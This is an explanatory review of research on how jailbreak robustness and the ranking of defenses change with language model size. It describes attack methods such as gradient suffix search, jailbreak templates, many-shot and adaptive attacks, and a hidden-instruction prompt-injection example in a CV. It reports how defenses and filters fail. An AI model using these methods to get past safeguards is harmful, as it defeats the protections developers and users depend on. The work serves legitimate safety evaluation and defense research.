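# Model Size and Jailbreak Robustness: How Adversarial Training and Other Defenses Rank from Small Language Models to Frontier Systems

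## What is being ranked, and what does model scale mean?

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers who turn such a model into a public assistant then add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests for harmful content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to August 2026, catalogued 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defenses.

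Researchers developed most of the defenses through experiments on models with roughly 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. The best-known commercial assistants almost certainly run on far larger models. A ranking of defenses on small models is useful to the people who run those assistants only if the order is the same for larger models.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as a direct attack, in which the user tries to get around the restrictions on the model's output. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example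 of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens and does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. Researchers test jailbreaks and prompt injections on different benchmarks, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

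### Attack success rate

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that work. Somebody has to decide whether an attempt worked, and that is the job of the judge, usually a classifier or another language model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, another survey, define the judge as a yes-or-no function of the response and the original harmful request. They leave the attacker's rewritten prompt out of it, since an attack may disguise a request so thoroughly that the intent no longer shows. (Judges also err, sometimes badly.) Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, write the rate as

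ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f is the target model, x₁ to x_N are the attacker's inputs for a harmful behavior y, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A response counts as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even when the result (a piece of malicious code, say) would not run. A weak model therefore earns no credit for safety by being incompetent.

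The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which requests are counted in the denominator, N. Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests with no attack attached and refuses 180 of them. An attacker then works on those 180 and gets harmful answers to 45, so the ASR is 45/180, or 25%. Counting all 200 requests, including the 20 the model answered without any attack, would give 65/200, or 32.5%, but that figure would mix failures to refuse plain requests with failures to resist the attack.

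In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments across model sizes and counted only the inputs that a model handled correctly before the attack. This rule matters when comparing models of different sizes. Among the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that they tested, the model with 0.5 billion parameters refused 55.6% of harmful questions before any attack, and the model with 14 billion refused 98.1%. Without the rule, the small model would start with an apparent ASR of 44%. But the rule also means that each model faces a slightly different set of questions, and the small model faces only those it already refused, which may be the easy ones.

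Testers who use several attacks often report an at-least-one ASR, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on 45 of 180 requests, with 15 in common, the at-least-one ASR is 75/180, about 42%. Adding attacks can raise this figure but never lower it, so two at-least-one ASRs are comparable only if they use the same set of attacks.

### Attacks

Gradient search treats a jailbreak as an optimization problem. The standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the target model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, to search for a string of tokens that makes the model fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute required at 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a 20-token suffix. Other attacks use a second language model to rewrite the request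 repeatedly in response to the target's replies. Fixed templates are ready-made framings, often role-play, that an attacker can put around any request with almost no effort. Long-context attacks fill a model's input with many examples for it to imitate. Howe and colleagues cite earlier work that found these attacks often more successful on larger models with longer inputs. In human red-teaming, people look for failures by hand. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 participants broke every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks broke none.

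An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which GCG requires. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, which may include token probabilities or only text. Commercial models normally allow only black-box access, but this doesn't fully protect them because, as NIST notes, suffixes optimized on a model with public weights can transfer to closed models.

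It also matters whether the attacker responds to the defense. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs written before the defense existed, while an adaptive attack targets the particular defense under test. Nasr and colleagues tested two prompt injection defenses that draw the model's attention back to the user's task. The ASR was as low as 1% on the benchmark's static attacks, but above 95% for both defenses against an adaptive search. A low ASR is therefore uninformative unless we know which kind of attack produced it, and most published figures for small models come from static attacks or from generic optimizers with modest budgets.

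### Defenses

Safety training is the baseline that nearly every public assistant has. Adversarial training also trains the model on inputs that an attack has optimized to make it fail. Some defenses change internal representations, the patterns of activity inside the network, so that harmful requests lead to refusal or to nothing useful. Protective prompts add safety instructions without changing the model. Input and output filters are separate classifiers that block a harmful request before it reaches the model or a harmful answer before it reaches the user.

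Mazeika and colleagues separate model-level defenses, which alter the model, from system-level defenses such as filters, which surround it. A developer has to repeat adversarial training for each model, and Xu and colleagues point out that every repetition takes compute, expertise and good data. The same filter can sit in front of a small model or a huge one. Filters might therefore carry over between sizes better than training does, though a more capable model may also be better at following a disguised request that a small filter misses.

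A frontier system is a leading deployed model together with the filters and monitors around it. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), frontier laboratories deploy safeguards that block harmful inputs and outputs. An attack on such a system has to get past both the model and its safeguards, whereas most academic experiments test a model with only one defense added.

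### Four meanings of "larger"

Model scale usually means parameter count. But people also call a model larger when its pretraining (the long first stage of learning from raw text) used more compute, when it scores higher on capability tests, or when it belongs to a newer generation.

Pretraining compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Howe and colleagues used two model families that differ widely in training tokens. Pythia, an openly documented research family, has models of up to 12 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens. Qwen2.5 models were trained on 18 trillion. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 is only slightly larger than the largest Pythia, but it was trained on about sixty times as many tokens and took roughly seventy times the compute.

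Capability also varies among models with the same parameter count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for capability per parameter on reasoning benchmarks. At that pace, a 7-billion-parameter model would reason about as well as a model of some 75 billion parameters released a year earlier. But across 100 models with public weights, released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a given size did not measurably improve. A recent small model may therefore reason as well as an old large one but know no more than an old small one, so its place in a ranking by "capability" depends on the test. Most developers of closed models do not publish parameter counts, so the same paper tries to estimate them from how many facts a model can recall.

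Newer models differ from older ones in ways unrelated to size. Mia and colleagues observe that modern models often resist plain harmful requests better than earlier ones because developers now explicitly train them to respect safety constraints. Comparing a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 with a much larger one from 2026 therefore reflects three years of changes in safety training as well as the difference in size.

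The best remedy is to compare models within a family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer released together with similar data and training. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which includes models from different families, reports attack success rates (ASRs) of 30.8% for Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters, 18.4% for Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, and 62.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The two Llama results suggest that size helps, but the difference between them is much smaller than the gap between either one and Mistral. The Llama comparison is also imperfect because the two models come from different releases.

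### Rankings and rank correlation

A defense ranking orders defenses by attack success rate (ASR) on one model under one set of attacks, from lowest to highest. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 when the order is the same, 0 when there is no relation, and −1 when the order is exactly reversed. Here is an invented example with four defenses.

| Defense | ASR, small model | Rank | ASR, large model | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
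|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 5% | 1 | 15% | 2 | 1 |
| Representation change | 10% | 2 | 20% | 3 | 1 |
| Output filter | 20% | 3 | 10% | 1 | 4 |
| Protective prompt | 40% | 4 | 45% | 4 | 0 |

With n defenses and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a defense's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The rankings agree weakly, and choosing the top-ranked defense on the small model would have missed the best one on the large model.

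With only four defenses, a high ρ can easily arise by chance. Four of the 24 possible orders give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so a random order would appear to agree strongly one time in six. ρ also compares only the order of the defenses, which is easier to predict than how well each one will work. If the four ASRs on the large model were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in the original order, ρ would be a perfect 1, but none of the defenses would be worth much.

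Rankings also change for reasons other than size. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, a defense that paraphrases each input before the model answers cut the ASR on Llama-3.1 from 45% to 5%. On the Mistral model, the ASR rose from 50% to 60%, but that is a difference of only 2 successes in 20 prompts and may be noise. A reminder prompt tied with paraphrasing on Llama-3.1 and clearly beat it on Mistral. The two models are almost the same size, so a change in rankings between a 7-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model would not by itself show that size was the cause.

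Ranking defenses by ASR alone can also reward a useless one. Mia and colleagues tested 16 defenses on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Two defenses had an ASR of 0% on plain harmful requests but also rejected every harmless request in the test. On a combined score for security, usefulness and speed, a reminder prompt ranked first on Qwen and a method called Self-Eval ranked first on Llama. Using no added defense ranked third on Qwen and second on Llama.

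### Why the experiments stop near 7 billion parameters

Researchers test defenses on small models mainly because of cost. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, to produce a single GCG input against a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, testing one defense on one model with one input for each of the benchmark's 200 standard behaviors takes some 67 hours, and testing ten defenses would take nearly a month. Adversarially training a model of that size took them 16 hours on eight A100s. Memory is also a limit. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model occupies 14 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model occupies 140, more than the 96 gigabytes on the server that Mia and colleagues used. Howe and colleagues stopped at 14 billion parameters because they lacked the compute to go further, although the Qwen2.5 family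 goes up to 72 billion. *GUARD-SLM* (2026), which proposes a defense that reads a model's internal activity, tested it thoroughly only on small models for the same reason.

The other obstacle is that outsiders do not have the weights of commercial frontier models, which are needed for GCG, adversarial training and any method that reads or changes internal representations. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, used models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, explaining that frontier models required more compute than was available and that attacking proprietary ones would have broken their terms of service.

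Applying results from these small models to larger ones requires three assumptions that can fail separately. The first concerns default robustness, or whether a larger model is harder to attack before anyone adds a defense. The second is that adversarial training helps a large model at least as much as a small one for the same effort. The third is that defenses keep the same ranking as models grow, up to frontier systems. For example, a larger model could be no safer by default but still gain more from each round of adversarial training, and every defense could weaken with size without changing the ranking.

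## Are larger models harder to attack when nobody has trained them to resist?

Larger language models usually read, write and reason better than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues, most of them at the research organization FAR.AI, tested whether larger models are also harder to fool, using models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. Among models without safety training, the larger ones were only sometimes more robust.

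### Where the optimism came from

Researchers in computer vision have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model fail, for over a decade. Howe and colleagues cite several studies in which deeper or wider image classifiers resisted attacks better. More recently, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They changed colors, laid geometric masks over the pictures, added corruptions and switched artistic styles, then fitted this formula, with the ASR in percent:

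ASR = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

The formula gives an ASR of 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. Larger models also tend to have more training data, so the researchers fitted both factors together. In that fit, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the ASR by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only half a point.

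Individual models deviate widely from the trend line. The formula predicts an ASR of about 20% for DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, but its measured ASR was 10.3%. None of the attacks used gradients, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the trend would hold against attacks that do. Under the heaviest masks, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognized.

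Adversarially trained image models give less reason for optimism. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that their robustness does not grow in proportion to their size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a record of 73.71% accuracy under a strong set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, compared with 93.68% on clean images. A model with 79 million parameters also beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million and was too large for the compute its developers had put into it. Zimmerli and colleagues, summarizing this work, report that robustness levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

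For language models, the main early evidence came from Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to make models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attempts. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model;
- the same model with a prompt containing 14 examples of good behavior;
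- a version that generated 16 answers and kept those that a separate scoring model rated least harmful;
- a version trained to earn high ratings from the scoring model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

By the scoring model's ratings, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no trend. The 16-answer version was the hardest to attack at every size, though the researchers thought it often stayed harmless by giving evasive answers.

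The RLHF result is weaker than it looks. Those models were trained to score well with a scoring model, and the ratings also came from a scoring model. The researchers also paired each larger RLHF model with a larger scoring model, so both sizes increased together. When the crowdworkers rated their own success, no clear trend with size appeared in any version, but these ratings were noisy. When reviewers scored the same conversations again, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Howe and colleagues also point out that three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

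### Why use classifiers?

A chat model that nobody has trained to refuse will answer many harmful requests without a jailbreak, so its attack success rate is a poor measure of its robustness. To isolate the effect of size on robustness, researchers need a task whose correct answers don't depend on safety training.

Classification makes it easier to compare models of very different sizes. A spam email is still spam after somebody adds ten odd tokens to the end, so an attack succeeds when it turns a correct label into a wrong one, and no judge has to interpret a free-form answer. Even a Pythia classifier with 7.6 million parameters labeled at least 98% of emails correctly before any attack. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, by contrast, only those with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90% of harmful questions before an attack, which leaves a narrow range of sizes for a fair comparison.

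Howe and colleagues used ten sizes of Pythia, along with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced each pretrained model's last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model for three passes over 20,000 examples. Because of the replaced layer, the smallest Pythia has 7.6 million parameters in their results instead of its nominal 14 million, and the largest has 11.6 billion.

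| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy before attack, smallest Pythia | Accuracy before attack, largest Pythia | GCG steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | 10 |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | Are two passwords the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% | 2 |
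| Helpful | Which of two chats is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% | 2 |
| Harmless | Which of two chats is more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% | 2 |

(The accuracies are the lowest that Howe and colleagues recorded for each size.)

They used three attacks, each of which adds a short string of tokens to the end of the input. RandomToken tries up to 1,280 random strings. BEAST builds a string token by token without using gradients. GCG, the gradient search described earlier, searched for a separate string for each input, which makes it much stronger than a search for one string that fools the model on many inputs.

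The GCG runs used only 2 or 10 steps, depending on the task. The researchers chose these lengths to keep the ASR from getting stuck at 0% or 100%, where differences between sizes disappear. With 128 candidates per step, an attack tested 256 or 1,280 candidates, well under 1% of a standard GCG run. The ASR therefore can't be compared across tasks, and a model that did well here might fail against a longer search. The experiment can still show whether the ASR falls with size within one task.

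### Mixed results

On IMDB, size seemed to help a lot. The median ASR was almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model and under 20% for the largest. Some of that difference may reflect competence, since the smallest model was also the worst at judging reviews. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a reanalysis of the public Pythia data, excluded the smallest model from this task because its accuracy was below 90%.

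Spam is the clearest counterexample: the attack success rate rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters. On WordLength, larger models were no harder to attack, even though the largest was noticeably better at the task than the smallest.

The trends were flatter for Qwen2.5. Size helped somewhat on IMDB and Harmless, did not help on Spam, and had no obvious effect on Helpful. This is partly because the Qwen2.5 models covered a narrower range of sizes. The largest was 28 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 1,500 times for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that training data also matters, because Qwen2.5 was trained on a huge dataset that larger models had partly written. The other two attacks gave similarly mixed results on Pythia, as did BEAST on Qwen2.5.

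The Helpful results deserve extra caution. Counting only correct answers is supposed to separate robustness from ability, but the Pythia models at both ends of the range scored as low as 60.9% on a choice between two options. A model could reach that score by knowing just 22% of the answers and guessing the rest. Nearly two thirds of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, which even a weak attack can overturn.

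### How much is luck?

Pythia's developers trained each size once, so a difference between two sizes may be due to chance in those training runs. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the project, describes a partial test of this. The researchers took several versions of the same model, all saved during the last 3% of pretraining, and turned each into a classifier. These versions should be nearly identical, but among the larger models tested, which went up to about a billion parameters, their robustness varied widely.

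The random seed, which sets the chance elements of training or of the attack, mattered too. Together, such factors could outweigh a doubling in model size and sometimes a tenfold increase. The researchers suggest that training can produce many solutions that work equally well on normal inputs but differ under attack, and that model size has little effect on whether training finds a robust one. They could not test this fully because they would have had to pretrain several models of the same size from scratch.

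If neither has had safety training, a single 70-billion-parameter model could by chance be harder or easier to attack than a single 7-billion-parameter one.

Later experiments by other groups gave mixed results. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested reward models, which score chat answers for use in training assistants. The three models had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and, as far as the researchers knew, no adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool. But one attack, which inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose, worked more often on larger models.

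*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from 21 pretrained language models that had to learn a task from examples in a prompt an attacker had tampered with. Models with more capacity tolerated more tampering, and instruction fine-tuning did not explain the trend. Capacity here mainly means the width of a model's attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another, and it does not always rise with parameter count. A 3-billion-parameter model with more layers than a 7-billion-parameter one, and heads of the same width, scored slightly better (0.60 against 0.57). Models with less than 70% accuracy on clean prompts tolerated almost no tampering, so growing past that threshold helped for a reason that has little to do with resisting attacks.

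### The one clean trend

Howe and colleagues also tested text generation, using chat versions of Qwen2.5 and harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged from each answer whether the attack had succeeded. In this test, each larger model resisted GCG better than the next smaller one.

But these models had already had safety training, which Howe and colleagues believe explains the trend. In their adversarial training experiments, larger models learned more from each round, and the researchers suspect that ordinary safety training works the same way. If so, size helps mainly by making the training more effective. The results from Ganguli and colleagues fit this account, since only the models trained with RLHF became harder to attack at larger sizes.

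This is still an inference, because the StrongREJECT test differed from the classification tests in the task, the judge and the kind of model, as well as in safety training. The obvious control, testing the same models without safety training, is hard to run because those models would refuse too few questions for an attack to overturn. Canale adds that the Qwen2.5 sizes differ in architecture and pretraining settings, so even a smooth trend within this family is not purely an effect of size.

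### What classifiers can tell us about chat models

The classifier results apply most directly to other classifiers, including the filters that developers put around chat models. Larger filters are not reliably better either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma filter scored 62.4% and the 9-billion-parameter version scored 54.7%. Meta's LlamaGuard-3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion. These are overall classification scores, so they don't isolate resistance to attack, but on these results size alone is no reason to choose the larger filter.

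Chat models are even less like the classifiers in these experiments. A jailbreak has to get a model to write a whole answer that it learned to withhold, while an attacker can fool a spam filter by changing one decision between two labels. A spam filter also has no conflict between helping and refusing. Howe, Zając and colleagues tested only strings added to the input, leaving rephrased requests and prompts written by another model for later work. Canale says that robustness measured on fine-tuned classifiers is not direct evidence about the alignment of assistants.

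The results weaken the common hope that robustness comes automatically with general ability. Classification was a favorable test of the value of size, with clear right answers and models spanning three orders of magnitude, yet the benefit still depended on the task. Howe and colleagues acknowledge that the condition they tested is artificial, because developers usually give public assistants safety training before release.

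## Do larger safety-trained chat models resist jailbreaks better?

Two comparisons that include models of 70 billion parameters or more have produced conflicting results on whether size helps safety-trained chat models resist jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) concluded that size made no difference within a model family. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found that the attack success rate (ASR) fell steeply as models grew.

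### A flat line and a steep decline

Mazeika and colleagues attacked 33 models with 18 methods. To study size, they used four of those methods to compare models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from six families. The attack success rate stayed roughly level within each family but differed greatly between families. GCG, for example, succeeded on 31.8% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 30.2% against the 13-billion version. They concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size. Ganguli and colleagues had earlier reported that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew.

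Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were an exception, with attacks succeeding more often on the largest models. The judge counted these attacks as successful only if the output contained the protected text, whereas a clear attempt was enough for all other requests. The researchers suspect that small models could not reproduce the text. If so, the exception reflects what a model can do and is weak evidence of what it will refuse.

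Pal, an independent researcher, tested twelve models. Those with published sizes ranged from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests twice, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. The requests covered five kinds of harm in equal numbers. The last two columns of the table give the rise from plain requests to templates.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | ASR, plain | ASR, templates | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
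|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 2.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 1.79 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 16.8% | 65.2% | 48.4 | 2.23 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.6 | 1.91 |
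| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.0 | 2.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 1.8% | 12.0% | 10.2 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | unpublished | 2.0% | 13.4% | 11.4 | 2.03 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | unpublished | 1.8% | 9.4% | 7.6 | 1.73 |

In both the Qwen and Llama families, the largest model had the lowest ASR and the smallest had the highest, with and without templates. With 400 requests per test, sampling error is at most about 5 points either way, far less than the drop from 51.2% to 12.6%.

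These figures count every request, including those that a model answered without a template. Excluding those requests changes the figures little. If every request that succeeded without a template also succeeded with one, the ASR on the remaining requests would be 67% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 46% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 11% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

### Why percentage points mislead

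The templates raised the ASR of the smallest Qwen2.5 by 59.0 points and that of the largest by 10.8 points, so they seem to have hurt the small model more than five times as much. In relative terms they seem to have hurt the large model slightly more, since its ASR rose sevenfold and the small model's rose sixfold. Both measures depend on the starting ASR. Because an ASR cannot exceed 100%, a model that starts at 11.8% can rise at most about 8.5-fold, while one that starts at 1.8% could rise 55-fold.

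Pal therefore compares odds, the number of successes per failure. If p is the ASR, the odds are p/(1 − p). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, and the shift caused by the templates is

s = ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))

where p₁ is the ASR on plain requests and p₂ the ASR with templates.

For Qwen2.5-72B, the odds of success on plain requests are 0.018/0.982 = 0.0183, or one success for about 55 failures. With templates, they rise 7.87-fold to 0.126/0.874 = 0.1442, or one success for about seven failures. This is a log-odds shift of ln(7.87) = 2.06. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the odds rise 10.9-fold, from 0.0965 to 1.049, a shift of 2.39. On the log-odds scale, the templates affected the two models about equally.

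The rest of the difference was already present on plain requests, where the odds of success against the 7-billion-parameter model were five times those against the 72-billion-parameter model. If the templates had multiplied the larger model's odds by the same 10.9, its ASR would have reached about 17%, still far below the smaller model's 51.2%.

Across the twelve models the shift ranged from 1.7 to 2.9. It averaged 2.33 for the six small models and 2.00 for the six large ones, a difference of 0.33 with a margin of error that reaches down to zero. Even this small difference may come from the judge. The plain ASR of 1.8% for Qwen2.5-72B amounts to about seven replies out of 400. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent replies would account for about four of the seven. Pal corrects for such errors with

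corrected ASR = (observed ASR − f)/(d − f)

where f is the share of innocent replies that the judge flags and d is the share of real successes that it detects. With f = 1% and d = 90%, which are assumptions and not measurements, the difference between small and large models shrinks from 0.33 to 0.03. If f were above about 1.8%, errors by the judge could explain every plain success recorded against the best models.

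Testing models with plain requests therefore ranks them in nearly the same order as template attacks do (Spearman's ρ was 0.96), but it badly understates the risk for all of them. The size advantage still matters despite the log-odds argument, because people who deploy a model care whether templates work on half of all requests or on an eighth.

### How much of the decline is due to size?

Pal ran the models below 8 billion parameters on a free graphics processor, compressed to 4 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16. The larger ones ran on commercial hosting services, which may add their own filters. So the 7-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5 differ in compression, hosting and the settings for choosing the next token, as well as in size. The Llama comparison mixes two releases, 3.2 for the small models and 3.1 for the large one. Pal did not run the same model both locally and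 through a host, which would have shown how much these differences matter.

The judge was also least reliable where the ASR was highest. One person rechecked a tenth of the replies, and Pal measured that person's agreement with the judge using Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Agreement was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B but 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across the twelve models, it fell almost linearly as the ASR rose (correlation −0.96).

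Many replies from small models were incoherent, neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer. Such replies made up 31.1% of those from Qwen2.5-0.5B, 12.3% from the 7-billion-parameter version and 1.4% from the 72-billion-parameter version. As a stress test, Pal subtracted all of them from the ASR, as if the judge had wrongly counted every one as a success. The ASR was then 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2% for the three Qwen2.5 models, and 40.9%, 36.4% and 15.3% for the three Llama models.

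Pal concludes that the size effect survives after accounting for the judge's errors, and the drop from the small models to those with about 70 billion parameters does. But the decline among the small models nearly vanishes, at least for Qwen, leaving a single step between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The experiment switched from compressed local models to hosted ones at the same point, so that step may partly reflect the difference in hosting.

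*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* avoids that problem by running all seven of its models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters, locally. Larger models tended to be harder to jailbreak (ρ = −0.64), but with seven models a correlation that strong can arise by chance (p = 0.12). The largest model, Phi-4, also served as the judge, which complicates the comparison by size.

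In the same work, the measured gap between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B depended on the judge. A judge that looked for refusal phrases gave them ASRs of 16.8% and 40.8%, while a language model judging the same replies gave 17.2% and 18.4%. Part of the reason for the 40.8% figure was that the phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so the judge counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1's refusals, written with curly apostrophes, as successful attacks.

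### Two models out of place

Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, had less than half the ASR of Llama-3.2-3B in Pal's template test. Pal calls this lead the least stable result because it depends on how incoherent replies are scored and because Phi was the only local model that always chose the most probable next token. Subtracting incoherent replies still leaves Phi ahead, with an ASR of 16.2% compared with 36.4% for Llama-3.2-3B.

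This result did not hold in a different experiment. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, always selecting the most probable next token. Averaged over twelve attacks, including plain requests, the attack success rate was 36.1% for Phi-3.5-mini, 39.3% for Llama-3.2-3B and 38.4% for Gemma-2-2B. On jailbreak templates written by people, the closest match to Pal's attack, Phi did worse than Llama, with a rate of 28.0% compared with 16.9%.

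Mixtral-8x7B, by contrast, is less robust than its size suggests. It has 47 billion parameters, but the templates succeeded on 41.0% of requests, close to the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 13 billion, for each token. By that count it falls between the 7-billion and 70-billion models, and its ASR also falls between theirs. The mixture-of-experts design is probably not the cause, because DeepSeek-V3 shares it and was among the hardest models to jailbreak. Mixtral is the oldest of the twelve models, so dated safety training explains its result just as well as the lower parameter count does.

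The DeepSeek-V3 result also provides no evidence that the benefit of size continues beyond 70 billion parameters. The model has more than nine times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B, but their ASRs, 12.0% and 12.6%, are indistinguishable.

### The answer changes with the attack

Across 59 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no relation between size and average ASR (ρ = +0.11), but this average combines opposite trends for different attacks. Larger models were clearly easier to jailbreak with AutoDAN (ρ = +0.44) and SimpleAdaptive (ρ = +0.50), which both wrap a harmful request in fluent text.

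The researchers also ran the same tests on two larger models. One is a Qwen3 model, so that family can be compared from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Plain requests | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | Average of 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.3% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 48.6% | 70.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.0% | 10.0% | 95.7% | 40.6% |

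As the models grew, they refused more plain requests, but SimpleAdaptive succeeded against them far more often. AutoDAN worked best on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and hardly at all on the largest. The test had only 70 requests, so the two largest models differ by just two refusals on plain requests, but SimpleAdaptive's rise from 41.4% to 95.7% is far beyond chance.

StableLM, the other family with a larger member, showed a similar pattern. Plain requests succeeded on 75.7% and 61.4% of attempts against two versions with 1.6 billion parameters, and on 18.6% against the 12-billion version. SimpleAdaptive succeeded on 80.0% and 67.1% of attempts against the small versions, and on 94.3% against the large one.

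Other attacks also favor larger targets:

- Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025), in *Turning Logic Against Itself*, found that an attack exploiting a model's reasoning worked better on the larger model in every family they tested. The average difference was 8 to 12 points, depending on the set of requests.
- Many-shot jailbreaking, the long-context attack described earlier, is another example.
- Pal cites a study in which GCG succeeded on about 33% of requests against a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a larger DeepSeek model, and on 55% against a 32-billion version.

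Some attacks work about equally well at every size, while others don't, so the apparent effect of size depends on which attack is tested. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, requests hidden in ciphers or unusual spellings succeeded on 60% of attempts against the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, 60% against the 8-billion Llama-3.1 and 62% against the 14-billion Phi-4, though the judge rated very few of these answers as fully harmful. Requests framed as hypothetical succeeded on 82%, 26% and 32% of attempts against the same models.

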